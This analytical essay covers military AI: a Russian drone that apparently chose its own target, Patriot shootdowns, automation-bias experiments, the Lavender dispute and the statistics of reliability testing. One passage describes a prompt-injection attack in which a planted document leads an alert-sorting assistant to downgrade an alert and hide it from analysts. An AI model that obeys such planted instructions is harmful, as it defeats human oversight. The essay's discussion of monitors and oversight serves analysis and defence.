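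Both armies already use a more limited system, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator picks the target, and the software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. But in Zaporizhzhia, the operators designated no target within the area, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others, support the claim that the drone chose its own target. Investigators found cameras but no antennas in wreckage from this attack and others in the city, and air-defence officers detected no radio signals from the group of about six drones. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but weaker evidence about targeting, because a drone flying to stored coordinates would need no antenna either. The drones also carried a Jetson Orin, a cheap commercial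 Nvidia minicomputer that can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and that it held terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. A drone flying to stored coordinates might also carry such images.

The drone's code is the evidence that bears directly on targeting. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they had examined it and found that the drone had been trained to recognize and attack certain kinds of objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

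Most of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed minicomputers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, so the evidence for the hardware doesn't depend on Ukrainian testimony. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The two drones the reporters inspected had failed to explode and were largely intact. Ukrainian officers, investigators and experts concluded that the fatal drone had the same equipment and that its software selected the tanks. Bondar works in Washington, but her remark that the module was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI supports a general claim about those experiments, not a claim about this drone's last seconds. The Ukrainian account is plausible and quite detailed, but nobody outside Ukraine appears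 to have checked the code.

The drone never reached the tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48 died of their injuries. On the evening of the attack, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) quoted the regional administration's first account, which was that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station, killing two people and wounding nine. Death tolls often rise after the first reports, but the change in the place of impact matters more because only the later account clearly describes a miss.

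If the later version is correct, the operators chose the area, a petrol station in a city, and the software chose an object there. If the station was an ordinary civilian one, attacking it was unlawful no matter how well the software worked. Neither the operators' choice nor the software's directly caused the deaths. People died because the drone failed to fly over a building. A drone with fixed coordinates for the tanks might have hit the same wall, and a human pilot might or might not have avoided it.

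The strike is therefore weak evidence that a machine's choice of target has killed civilians, but better evidence that an army has built a weapon that is given a place and a category of object and decides the rest itself. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had also aimed such drones at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres. If the drone had flown a little higher and hit the tanks, any deaths would have come from a choice its operators had authorized it to make.

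An enemy can affect what a weapon chooses without changing its limits. Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that no longer recognizes the tanks may hit nothing, or it may choose whatever else nearby best matches its target, and trials on uncovered tanks would not show which it would do.

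An older claim comes closer to the pure case of a machine choosing whom to kill within an area. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a report, with the caution "if true", that a Ukrainian drone-maker sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in a single test, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The maker wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting, and so has an interest in the story. If the report is accurate, the area was almost the only limit on what the drones could attack, and the absence of civilians would have depended on where the front happened to be.

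Kramer reports that some experts draw the opposite lesson from such weapons. They argue that armies should be required to use AI in munitions, because a weapon that checks its target before it strikes is safer than a bomb or shell that hits whatever is beneath it. This could well be right for some targets. A shell fired at the coordinates of a tank will hit the bus that has since parked there, and a weapon with a camera might not. But because the argument compares how the two weapons behave, it needs evidence of how well the AI weapon recognizes targets and holds back from striking, which the containment argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

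### Two Patriot shootdowns

Two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq are better examples because official inquiries have examined the deaths. In each, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed an allied aircraft. The Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects, and its crews work under rules about what they may fire at. Neither case involved a kill box, but both depended on the same kind of choice.

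A Patriot battery shot down the first aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado, on the night of 22 March, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had found that the battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and fired under its rules for self-defence. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so one would have been heading for the battery itself. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query and marked the aircraft as friendly, had failed. The board also blamed the wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles programmed into the Patriot, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

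DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes the American inquiry's finding that the crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". On the evidence of both inquiries, the Tornado is close to a pure case of harm done within authorized limits. The software's criteria allowed the wrong label, the rules allowed a launch at anything with that label, and two airmen died without anyone having exceeded their authority.

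The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributing factors. "Autonomous" meant that the battery was working on its own, without its normal communications, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) connects the mode with the battery's communications equipment and states that the operators shot the aircraft down after the system had misclassified it. The operators had less chance than usual to ask someone else what the object was.

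The crew also had very little time. A press report held by the AI Incident Database describes them as inexperienced and making a split-second decision. If the software's label had been correct, waiting could have killed them, so this was the kind of error most likely to make them fire. Because the crew had a role in the decision, the Tornado is not a case of a machine killing on its own. It does show that software can make much of a decision before a person is asked to complete it, a problem that decision aids share.

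Narrower criteria are the obvious remedy, but some real missiles might then go unlabelled too. Choosing the criteria requires measuring how the flight paths of aircraft and missiles overlap. In criticizing the criteria, the board was criticizing the envelope itself, after it had been in use and two people had died.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. A Patriot shot it down on 2 April, killing Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile. Because both batteries made the same mistake, their reports must have seemed to confirm each other.

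According to the inquiry's account, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre then concluded that it had to launch an interceptor quickly, and it ordered the battery that seemed to be the missile's target to "launch status". A Patriot can engage automatically, and in that mode a launcher that is ready needs no further command from its crew. The order to get ready was therefore the last human decision if the battery was in automatic mode. In manual mode, someone also had to press a button to fire.

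NBC printed part of its story under the subheading "Procedures violated", so the Hornet may not be as clear an example as the Tornado of harm done inside authorized limits. Both cases still matter for the loitering weapon, because in each the mistake was about what the object was, and no limit on place or time would have blocked the launch.

### A lawful target at the wrong moment

Better recognition would have prevented both shootdowns and would prevent the wrong attacks in the vehicle example. Another kind of harm within authorized limits could still occur even with perfect recognition.

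Suppose two nuclear-armed states have been fighting along their border for three days. At 13:00 a commander launches the loitering weapon into a kill box in open country, where an enemy armoured brigade is advancing and there are no civilians. At 13:30 the two governments agree to begin talks. No ceasefire is in force, so the brigade's vehicles are still lawful targets, but each side expects the other to hold back for a few hours. At 13:40 the weapon finds an armoured vehicle, identifies it correctly and destroys it with a general inside. The general's government concludes that the offer of talks was a trick to make him stop moving, and orders a missile strike on an airbase.

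The weapon made no error that a vehicle trial could have revealed. The target was military, the aim point was good and nobody else was hurt. The harm came from the timing and from who was in the vehicle, and a heat camera could not show either. Directive 3000.09 aims to reduce unintended engagements, but it isn't obvious that this was one, since at 13:00 the commander intended the weapon to hit armoured vehicles.

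Under the US Joint Chiefs' manual, staff can put a lawful target that needs special handling on a restricted list instead of the ordinary target list. The monitor could then use coordinates to protect a known headquarters or an early-warning radar at a fixed site, but this would not work for a vehicle that became important at 13:30, half an hour after launch.

The fault is largely the commander's for launching a weapon that can wait an hour in the middle of a crisis, as it would be for a commander who sent a pilot. But the decision to launch a loitering weapon has to remain a good one for longer. A shell lands within a minute or two of the order to fire, and an aircraft's crew can be called back at 13:31, while the loitering weapon may attack up to an hour after anyone last considered whether attacking was wise. Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons also centres on how long a weapon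 spends searching.

A data link would let the commander recall the weapon while the link worked, but armies want autonomous weapons partly because links fail. Hindustan Times reports that both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, while a drone with no link can't be jammed and doesn't give away its operator's position. Forces facing heavy jamming therefore have more reason to use weapons that choose their own targets, but they are often less able to recall them.

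## What a decision aid still controls when it can only recommend

The targeting aid carries no warhead, and nobody gets hurt until an officer approves one of its proposals and a crew acts on it. Its supplier can therefore point to a person who considers every target before anyone fires, a safeguard the loitering weapon lacks. How well that safeguard works depends on how much the aid has already determined before the officer sees a proposal, and on how often people catch its mistakes.

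### From raw data to a strike

In a hypothetical morning, the aid takes in six hours of drone video and several thousand intercepted phone calls. It picks out buildings and vehicles in the video, works out which phones were near them, and compares the results with patterns that its training data linked to enemy fighters. This yields 400 candidate targets. The aid scores and ranks them, sends the top 20 to an officer's screen, and drops the other 380 without anyone looking at them. Each entry on the screen has a picture, a score, a two-line summary of the evidence, and buttons to approve or reject. The officer approves 12, and a crew receives the coordinates.

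If the aid ranks a family's house fourth and leaves an enemy command post, ranked 31st, off the list it shows, the officer can reject the house but can't approve the command post. The list may also leave out whole kinds of response. An aid that proposes only strikes won't suggest watching a building for another day or asking an informant who lives there. Wei and Shu (2026) likewise argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that an armed force can keep a person in the loop and still lose control of its decisions if a commercial supplier effectively determines the available options.

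The order of the list matters because time and munitions run out. If the crew has six missiles and the officer works from the top, the ranking largely determines which six places get hit.

The decision aid's summary can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose it reports that a known fighter's phone spent three nights at the house, but omits an intercepted call in which the fighter said he had given the phone to his sister. The officer would probably reject the proposal after hearing the call, but has no reason to look for it.

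The confidence score affects how carefully the officer checks each proposal. If only 70 of every 100 proposals scored "90%" are correct, an officer who trusts the score will expect 10 mistakes where there are 30, and will probably spend too little time on each proposal.

The aid also affects the pace of work, because it can produce proposals faster than people can check them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the same system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This is a large military advantage, but it also means that far fewer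 people handle the evidence before it reaches the commander, and some of those 2,000 might have noticed an error. The Pentagon's newer Agent Network programme, which Richard and colleagues describe, uses software agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options.

An enemy who understands this arrangement can exploit it without breaking into anything. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives a civilian example involving an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. Without stealing a password or altering a database, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant will later retrieve. If the assistant treats them as instructions instead of evidence, it may downgrade a serious alert and fail to pass it to a human analyst. Someone who knew that the targeting aid read intercepted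 calls could try something similar by staging conversations for it to collect.

In all these cases the aid has stayed within its envelope.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple model shows what the officer's approval contributes:

wrongful actions = recommendations × error rate × share of errors approved

Suppose the aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them are wrong, and officers approve 70% of the wrong ones. If crews act on every approval, they carry out 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 70 wrongful strikes. Software that fired on its own recommendations would have carried out 100. Human approval is therefore worth having here, but it prevents only 30% of the wrongful strikes.

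The table varies the three quantities. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Recommendations | Error rate | Share of errors approved | Wrongful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 10% | 70% | 70 |
| Stricter officers | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| More accurate aid | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 35 |
| More accurate aid, more trusting officers | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| The same, with four times the output | 4,000 | 5% | 90% | 180 |

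The fourth row is there because the quantities affect one another. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen 19 good proposals in a row have less reason to suspect the twentieth. In this example, halving the aid's error rate therefore reduces wrongful strikes by less than half, from 70 to 45.

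In the last row, the commander uses the aid more because it has improved. Each proposal is half as likely to be wrong as in the starting case, but the total harm has more than doubled. A supplier who reported only the error rate would show an improvement. As the commander might point out, the extra strikes also destroyed far more military targets. That benefit may justify some of the harm, but it does not reduce the total.

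How fast the aid produces proposals also affects the time available to review each one. An officer who reviews 1,000 proposals over ten eight-hour days has almost five minutes for each. If the same proposals arrive and must be reviewed in one eight-hour day, the officer has about 29 seconds for each.

The model counts bad advice that people act on but leaves out missed warnings. It treats a mistaken strike on an empty lorry as equal to one on a crowded house. It also gives an average, which can hide clusters of software errors. If the aid has learned to treat any house with a satellite phone as a command post, its mistakes will resemble one another, and an officer who finds the first convincing will probably approve the rest.

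### What people do with machine advice

Testing the software can reveal its error rate, but measuring the share of errors that people approve requires watching them use it. Researchers have tried to measure something close to that share in several experiments.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone campaign with 12 destinations. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings in quick succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and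 they then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, but it warned participants only that it could be wrong.

When the robot disagreed, 135 university students reversed their identifications in 58.3% of cases, and 423 American adults who took part online did so in 67.3%. The students' first answers were correct 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the online group it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. A targeting aid doesn't need a face or a voice to have this effect, since people reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

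The loss of accuracy is a better sign of damage than the reversal rates, which also count the times a participant was wrong and the random disagreement led them to the correct answer. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might therefore resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

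People had good reasons to be unsure, because they couldn't look at the symbols again and nobody told them whether the robot had been right on earlier turns. Those who changed their answers had been less confident from the start. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies of soldiers and police officers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to a military job. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion,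 and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing too much confidence. An army that gives its officers a one-day course on AI might want to know whether the course has moved them towards the peak or past it. But the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate isn't always bad.

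Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to accept help, so these participants' willingness to change their minds is weak evidence of how a trained aircraft spotter would respond.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The analysis focuses on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted these figures for differences such as age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

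If the model used the cadets' rate instead of 70%, 100 wrong recommendations would lead to about eight wrongful strikes. That estimate is too low, because the experiment counted only people who changed their answers. It left out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI, though in a targeting cell they would also have approved the wrong recommendation. Cadets got 23% of the practice rounds wrong, so they may often have shared the AI's mistake.

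The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army with accurate test reports. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so an inflated test report may mislead careful users the most.

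People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In their experiment, they found aversion in about 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for civilians. Those figures look too high, because the calculation uses about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it appears to include many in which correct advice matched the participant's first answer.

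Most of these tasks have a right answer, but some military decisions depend on what to value. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a projected face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, with 4 million. After they chose, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. About 48% changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human.

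The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time, 28 moved again. Neither recommendation contained new facts. The adviser changed only which consideration it emphasized, as a targeting aid does whenever its summary leads with military value and puts the estimate of civilian deaths further down. Some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the robot group as a whole moved as much as the human one. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so repetition may account for some of the movement. Sixteen of the 30 also ended where they had started, which suggests that much of the influence was temporary, though a strike approved in the meantime would have been permanent.

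Simulations with civilian volunteers can show that people sometimes defer to worthless advice and can help identify what makes this more likely, such as uncertainty or a little knowledge of AI, but they can't establish the approval rate for a trained officer in a war. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The West Point result suggests that the groups do differ, by a factor of about two.

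The comparison between cadets and civilians doesn't establish that training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were volunteers from a single academy who knew more about AI. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey, so their answers may not reflect how tired officers would act in the fourth month of a campaign. Their low rate is a reason to measure the rate among serving officers, and an army would be unwise to assume either 8% or 70% before doing so.

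### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegations about a real decision aid concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in its war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to those accounts, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

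The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria.

Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post report and conclude that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

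If the alleged figures were accurate, and the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. These figures don't give the number of wrongful strikes, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and the allegations don't include the share of wrong names that officers approved.

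The accounts differ on where the main decision was made. In the officers' account, the review was too short to catch mistakes. Kahn and colleagues prefer the account in which commanders had largely decided how many mistakes to accept when they chose how much confidence a name required. A lower threshold adds names with weaker evidence, so even a careful reviewer would have more errors to find. Commanders can lower such a threshold during a war without changing the rule that a person must approve each strike.

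Records could settle much of the dispute, especially records of how long each reviewer spent, what evidence they opened and which proposals they rejected. Without them, outsiders have to choose between anonymous testimony and an official denial, neither of which provides much information about the quantity that matters most.

### Advice in a crisis

Decision aids may also advise on whether to escalate a war. In the border war described earlier, suppose the dead general's government asks a language model for options, and the head of government has ten minutes to decide. The model lists a missile strike on an airbase, a cyberattack on the enemy's radar and an advance across the border. Writing this list is within the model's envelope, which permits it to write text. But the list omits a phone call to ask whether the attack was deliberate.

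Earlier work mostly theorized about how AI might reason in a nuclear crisis, or surveyed people about it. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) instead has some of the most capable models make the decisions in simulated crises, and concludes that their reasoning is sophisticated. But a sophisticated argument for a missile strike could be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because a tired minister is more likely to accept it.

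A game of this kind can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, since a single instance is enough to prove it. The game is much weaker evidence of how often the model would give that advice in a government office. The designers decide what the players know, which moves are available and what counts as winning, and a model may choose differently if any of these changes. Because the game is fictional, a model trained on novels and war games may make the dramatic move that such stories usually contain. It may also behave better in a game than it would with a flood of contradictory intelligence reports.

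The games also leave out human approval. In a simulation like Payne's, the model's choice takes effect directly, whereas in a real government it would go through advisers and a head of government who might refuse it. The cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues did have to decide whether to follow advice, on a choice involving millions of deaths, and about half of them changed their choice. The two results still can't be multiplied to give a probability of war, because the models, people and questions were all different.

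Governments might also weaken human approval for strategic reasons. *AI Arms and Influence* discusses experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. A government that believed this would have an incentive to weaken the safeguard that the case for a decision aid depends on.

### The reply that a person still decides

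Defenders of advisory systems can answer that none of this transfers authority to the software, because the officer may reject any proposal and remains responsible for the ones that go ahead. Human staff have always filtered what commanders see, too. An intelligence chief decides which reports to pass on, what order to put them in, what to leave out and how certain to sound, and nobody thinks this puts the chief in command.

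The comparison with human staff is fair, and the experiments partly support it, since the robot and the human adviser influenced the cadets almost equally. But shared software can spread a mistake more widely. An analyst's blind spot affects one desk's work, and colleagues at the next desk may not share it. If every desk uses the same software, they all receive the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation, as it must have with the two Patriot batteries that misidentified the Hornet.

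In one of the more careful versions of the defence, Wei and Shu consider the phrase "human in the loop" inadequate because a person's presence in the process doesn't preserve authority. Richard and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that an operator's presence ensures oversight. Wei and Shu want the design itself to guarantee that authorized staff can reject an output without disrupting the work, that they can trace which model, data and rules produced it, that ambiguous or grave cases go automatically to a higher level, and that no output can trigger an attack directly.

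The ban on triggering an attack is the easiest of these to enforce. A run-time monitor can block coordinates from reaching the crew until an authorized officer signs them electronically. The monitor could also keep the approval button locked for three minutes, but it can't establish whether the officer spent that time weighing the evidence. The signature shows that somebody approved the strike, but the case for human approval as a safeguard also depends on that person having weighed the evidence.

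Officers need evidence that has not passed through the aid. In the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, a part of the aircraft that participants needed to see was completely hidden. The researchers left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could have checked the advice. An officer who sees only the aid's cropped picture and two-line summary cannot check the aid's advice either. Traceability helps, because the officer can open the original video or listen to the call about the sister. It doesn't help with evidence that the aid's sensors never collected, so some proposals need a second source, such as a patrol or another agency's reports.

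Having people record their own judgement before they see the advice is a sensible precaution, but the evidence suggests that it isn't enough. Participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. A targeting aid normally shows the officer its proposal first. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest either requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request. The supporting result they cite comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals.

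An officer also needs time, but time helps little without something to examine. Holbrook's participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked, but they could not recover the missing symbol from it. In five minutes, an officer can do a real check with the full video, but with only the summary may just become more confident in it. Some decisions, like that of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, have to be made in less than five minutes.

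The officer must also be able to refuse in practice. Suppose a commander expects 50 approvals a day, and officers must write a paragraph to justify each rejection but can approve with one click. They are allowed to reject a proposal, but approving it is easier. If a rejected target later turns out to be real, the officer may face an inquiry, while an officer who mistakenly approves a target can more easily put part of the blame on the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's own procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior officers, and training staff better would not correct it.

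An army can check whether these conditions hold by measuring how often its officers reject recommendations, but the overall rejection rate is a poor guide. In the starting case, 900 recommendations are correct and 100 are wrong. Suppose one team rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones. Another team rejects 75 at random, which on average catches 7.5 of the wrong ones and leaves 92.5 approved. Both teams reject 7.5% of recommendations, so an auditor who saw only that figure could not tell which team examines them.

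The useful figure is how often officers reject proposals known to be wrong. An army could measure this in exercises by mixing, say, 50 false proposals with genuine ones from past operations. If officers approve 35 of the false ones, the rejection rate is 30%. The false proposals should resemble the mistakes the aid really makes, since officers who spot an obvious blunder may still miss a plausible one. The test should also use the normal workload, because officers with five minutes per proposal will do better than officers with 29 seconds. Even then, the result may overstate how many errors officers catch in practice, because officers who suspect planted errors will search more carefully than officers on a night shift in a long war.

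## How much behavioural evidence an envelope still requires

With fifty planted proposals, an army can roughly estimate how often its officers catch mistakes. It needs far more trials to show that a weapon almost never attacks a bus, and the number depends on how much harm the envelope allows.

### From tolerable harm to a number of trials

Let *H* be the worst harm that one permitted use could do, *T* the expected harm per use that the responsible authority will tolerate, and *p* the chance that the system makes a harmful choice during a use. For the loitering weapon, a use is one flight. Most harmful choices would do less than *H*, but it is safest to assume that each does the worst. Expected harm is then *p* × *H*, which is tolerable if

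*p* ≤ *T*/*H*

The weapon's limits largely determine *H*, and the authority chooses *T*. Neither gives any information about *p*, so testers have to estimate it from trials.

Suppose they run *n* trials that are representative of real flights and independent of one another, and the weapon makes no harmful choice. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the standard formula for the chance of such a clean record, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The upper bound on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*. For that bound to be no higher than *T*/*H*, testers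 need

*n* ≥ 3*H*/*T*

Suppose the worst permitted strike would kill 20 people on a bus, and the authority will accept an average of one death per thousand flights. The weapon may then make a harmful choice on no more than one flight in 20,000, and showing this takes 60,000 trials without a failure. At 20 flights a day, that is more than eight years of testing. If a smaller warhead could kill at most two people, 6,000 trials would be enough, and testers could finish in 300 days.

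Limits therefore do reduce the evidence needed, in direct proportion to the worst harm they allow. But the need vanishes only when *H* ≤ *T*, because *p* can't be greater than 1. (At *H* = *T* the formula still gives three trials, but only because the approximation fails when *p* is large.)

The 95% figure for a clean record means that a weapon exactly on the borderline would have made at least one harmful choice in about 95 out of 100 such test programmes. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the weapon is safe. A weapon twice as safe as required would complete all 60,000 flights without a harmful choice only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a supplier needs a weapon about 28 times safer than the requirement.

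Testers can plan from the start to allow one harmful choice, but they then need about 95,000 flights. If engineers repair the software after a failure, the earlier flights are no longer tests of the same weapon. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without seeing one seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

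For the targeting aid, each proposal counts as one use, and a wrong proposal does harm only if an officer approves it. If officers approve one wrong proposal in ten, the aid can make ten times as many mistakes for the same expected harm, and testers need 6,000 trials instead of 60,000. But if the army assumes this rate and officers actually approve seven in ten, the expected harm could be seven times the tolerable level.

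### Where testing becomes impossible

One harmful choice in 20,000 flights is lenient compared with the civil aviation standard of about one failure in a billion flight hours. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a similar target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If a system just met that target, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail.

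Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six repairs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, engineers had run the system for 22 times as long as its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

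The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

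Simulation can shorten testing, especially for a system that makes few decisions. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, if testers can test each input in a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion target, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. They think these estimates are optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone must also check whether each answer was right.

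The loitering weapon is somewhere in between. Its software could process recordings of thousands of flights overnight, so the main obstacle is collecting the recordings and establishing what each vehicle was. An air force could fly the weapon's camera and software over real roads without a warhead and log every attack the software would have made. These flights would put nobody at risk from a strike and would resemble operational use more closely than trials on a test range.

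Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, offers some support for trying to measure software reliability. He says that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed.

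Testing cannot provide enough evidence when *H* is very large. The language model that advises a government during the border war can only write text, but suppose its worst permitted advice could start a war that kills a million people. With the same *T* of 0.001 deaths, it may give such advice at most once in a billion uses, and showing this would take three billion independent crises. Even if ministers reliably rejected 99 out of 100 disastrous recommendations, testers would still need 30 million. No government can stage that many crises, and nobody knows how to simulate them well enough to be representative.

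### What a narrow envelope saves

Defenders of containment can reply that a narrow envelope also makes testing easier. A weapon restricted to daylight, dry weather and a single stretch of desert meets far fewer conditions than one that may fly anywhere, so testers have less to sample.

However, the number of conditions doesn't appear in *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T*. If testers draw trials at random from the conditions in which forces will use the weapon, they need 60,000 trials for *H* = 20, whether the weapon flies over one valley or a whole continent. Similarly, a pollster needs about as many respondents for a small country as for a large one.

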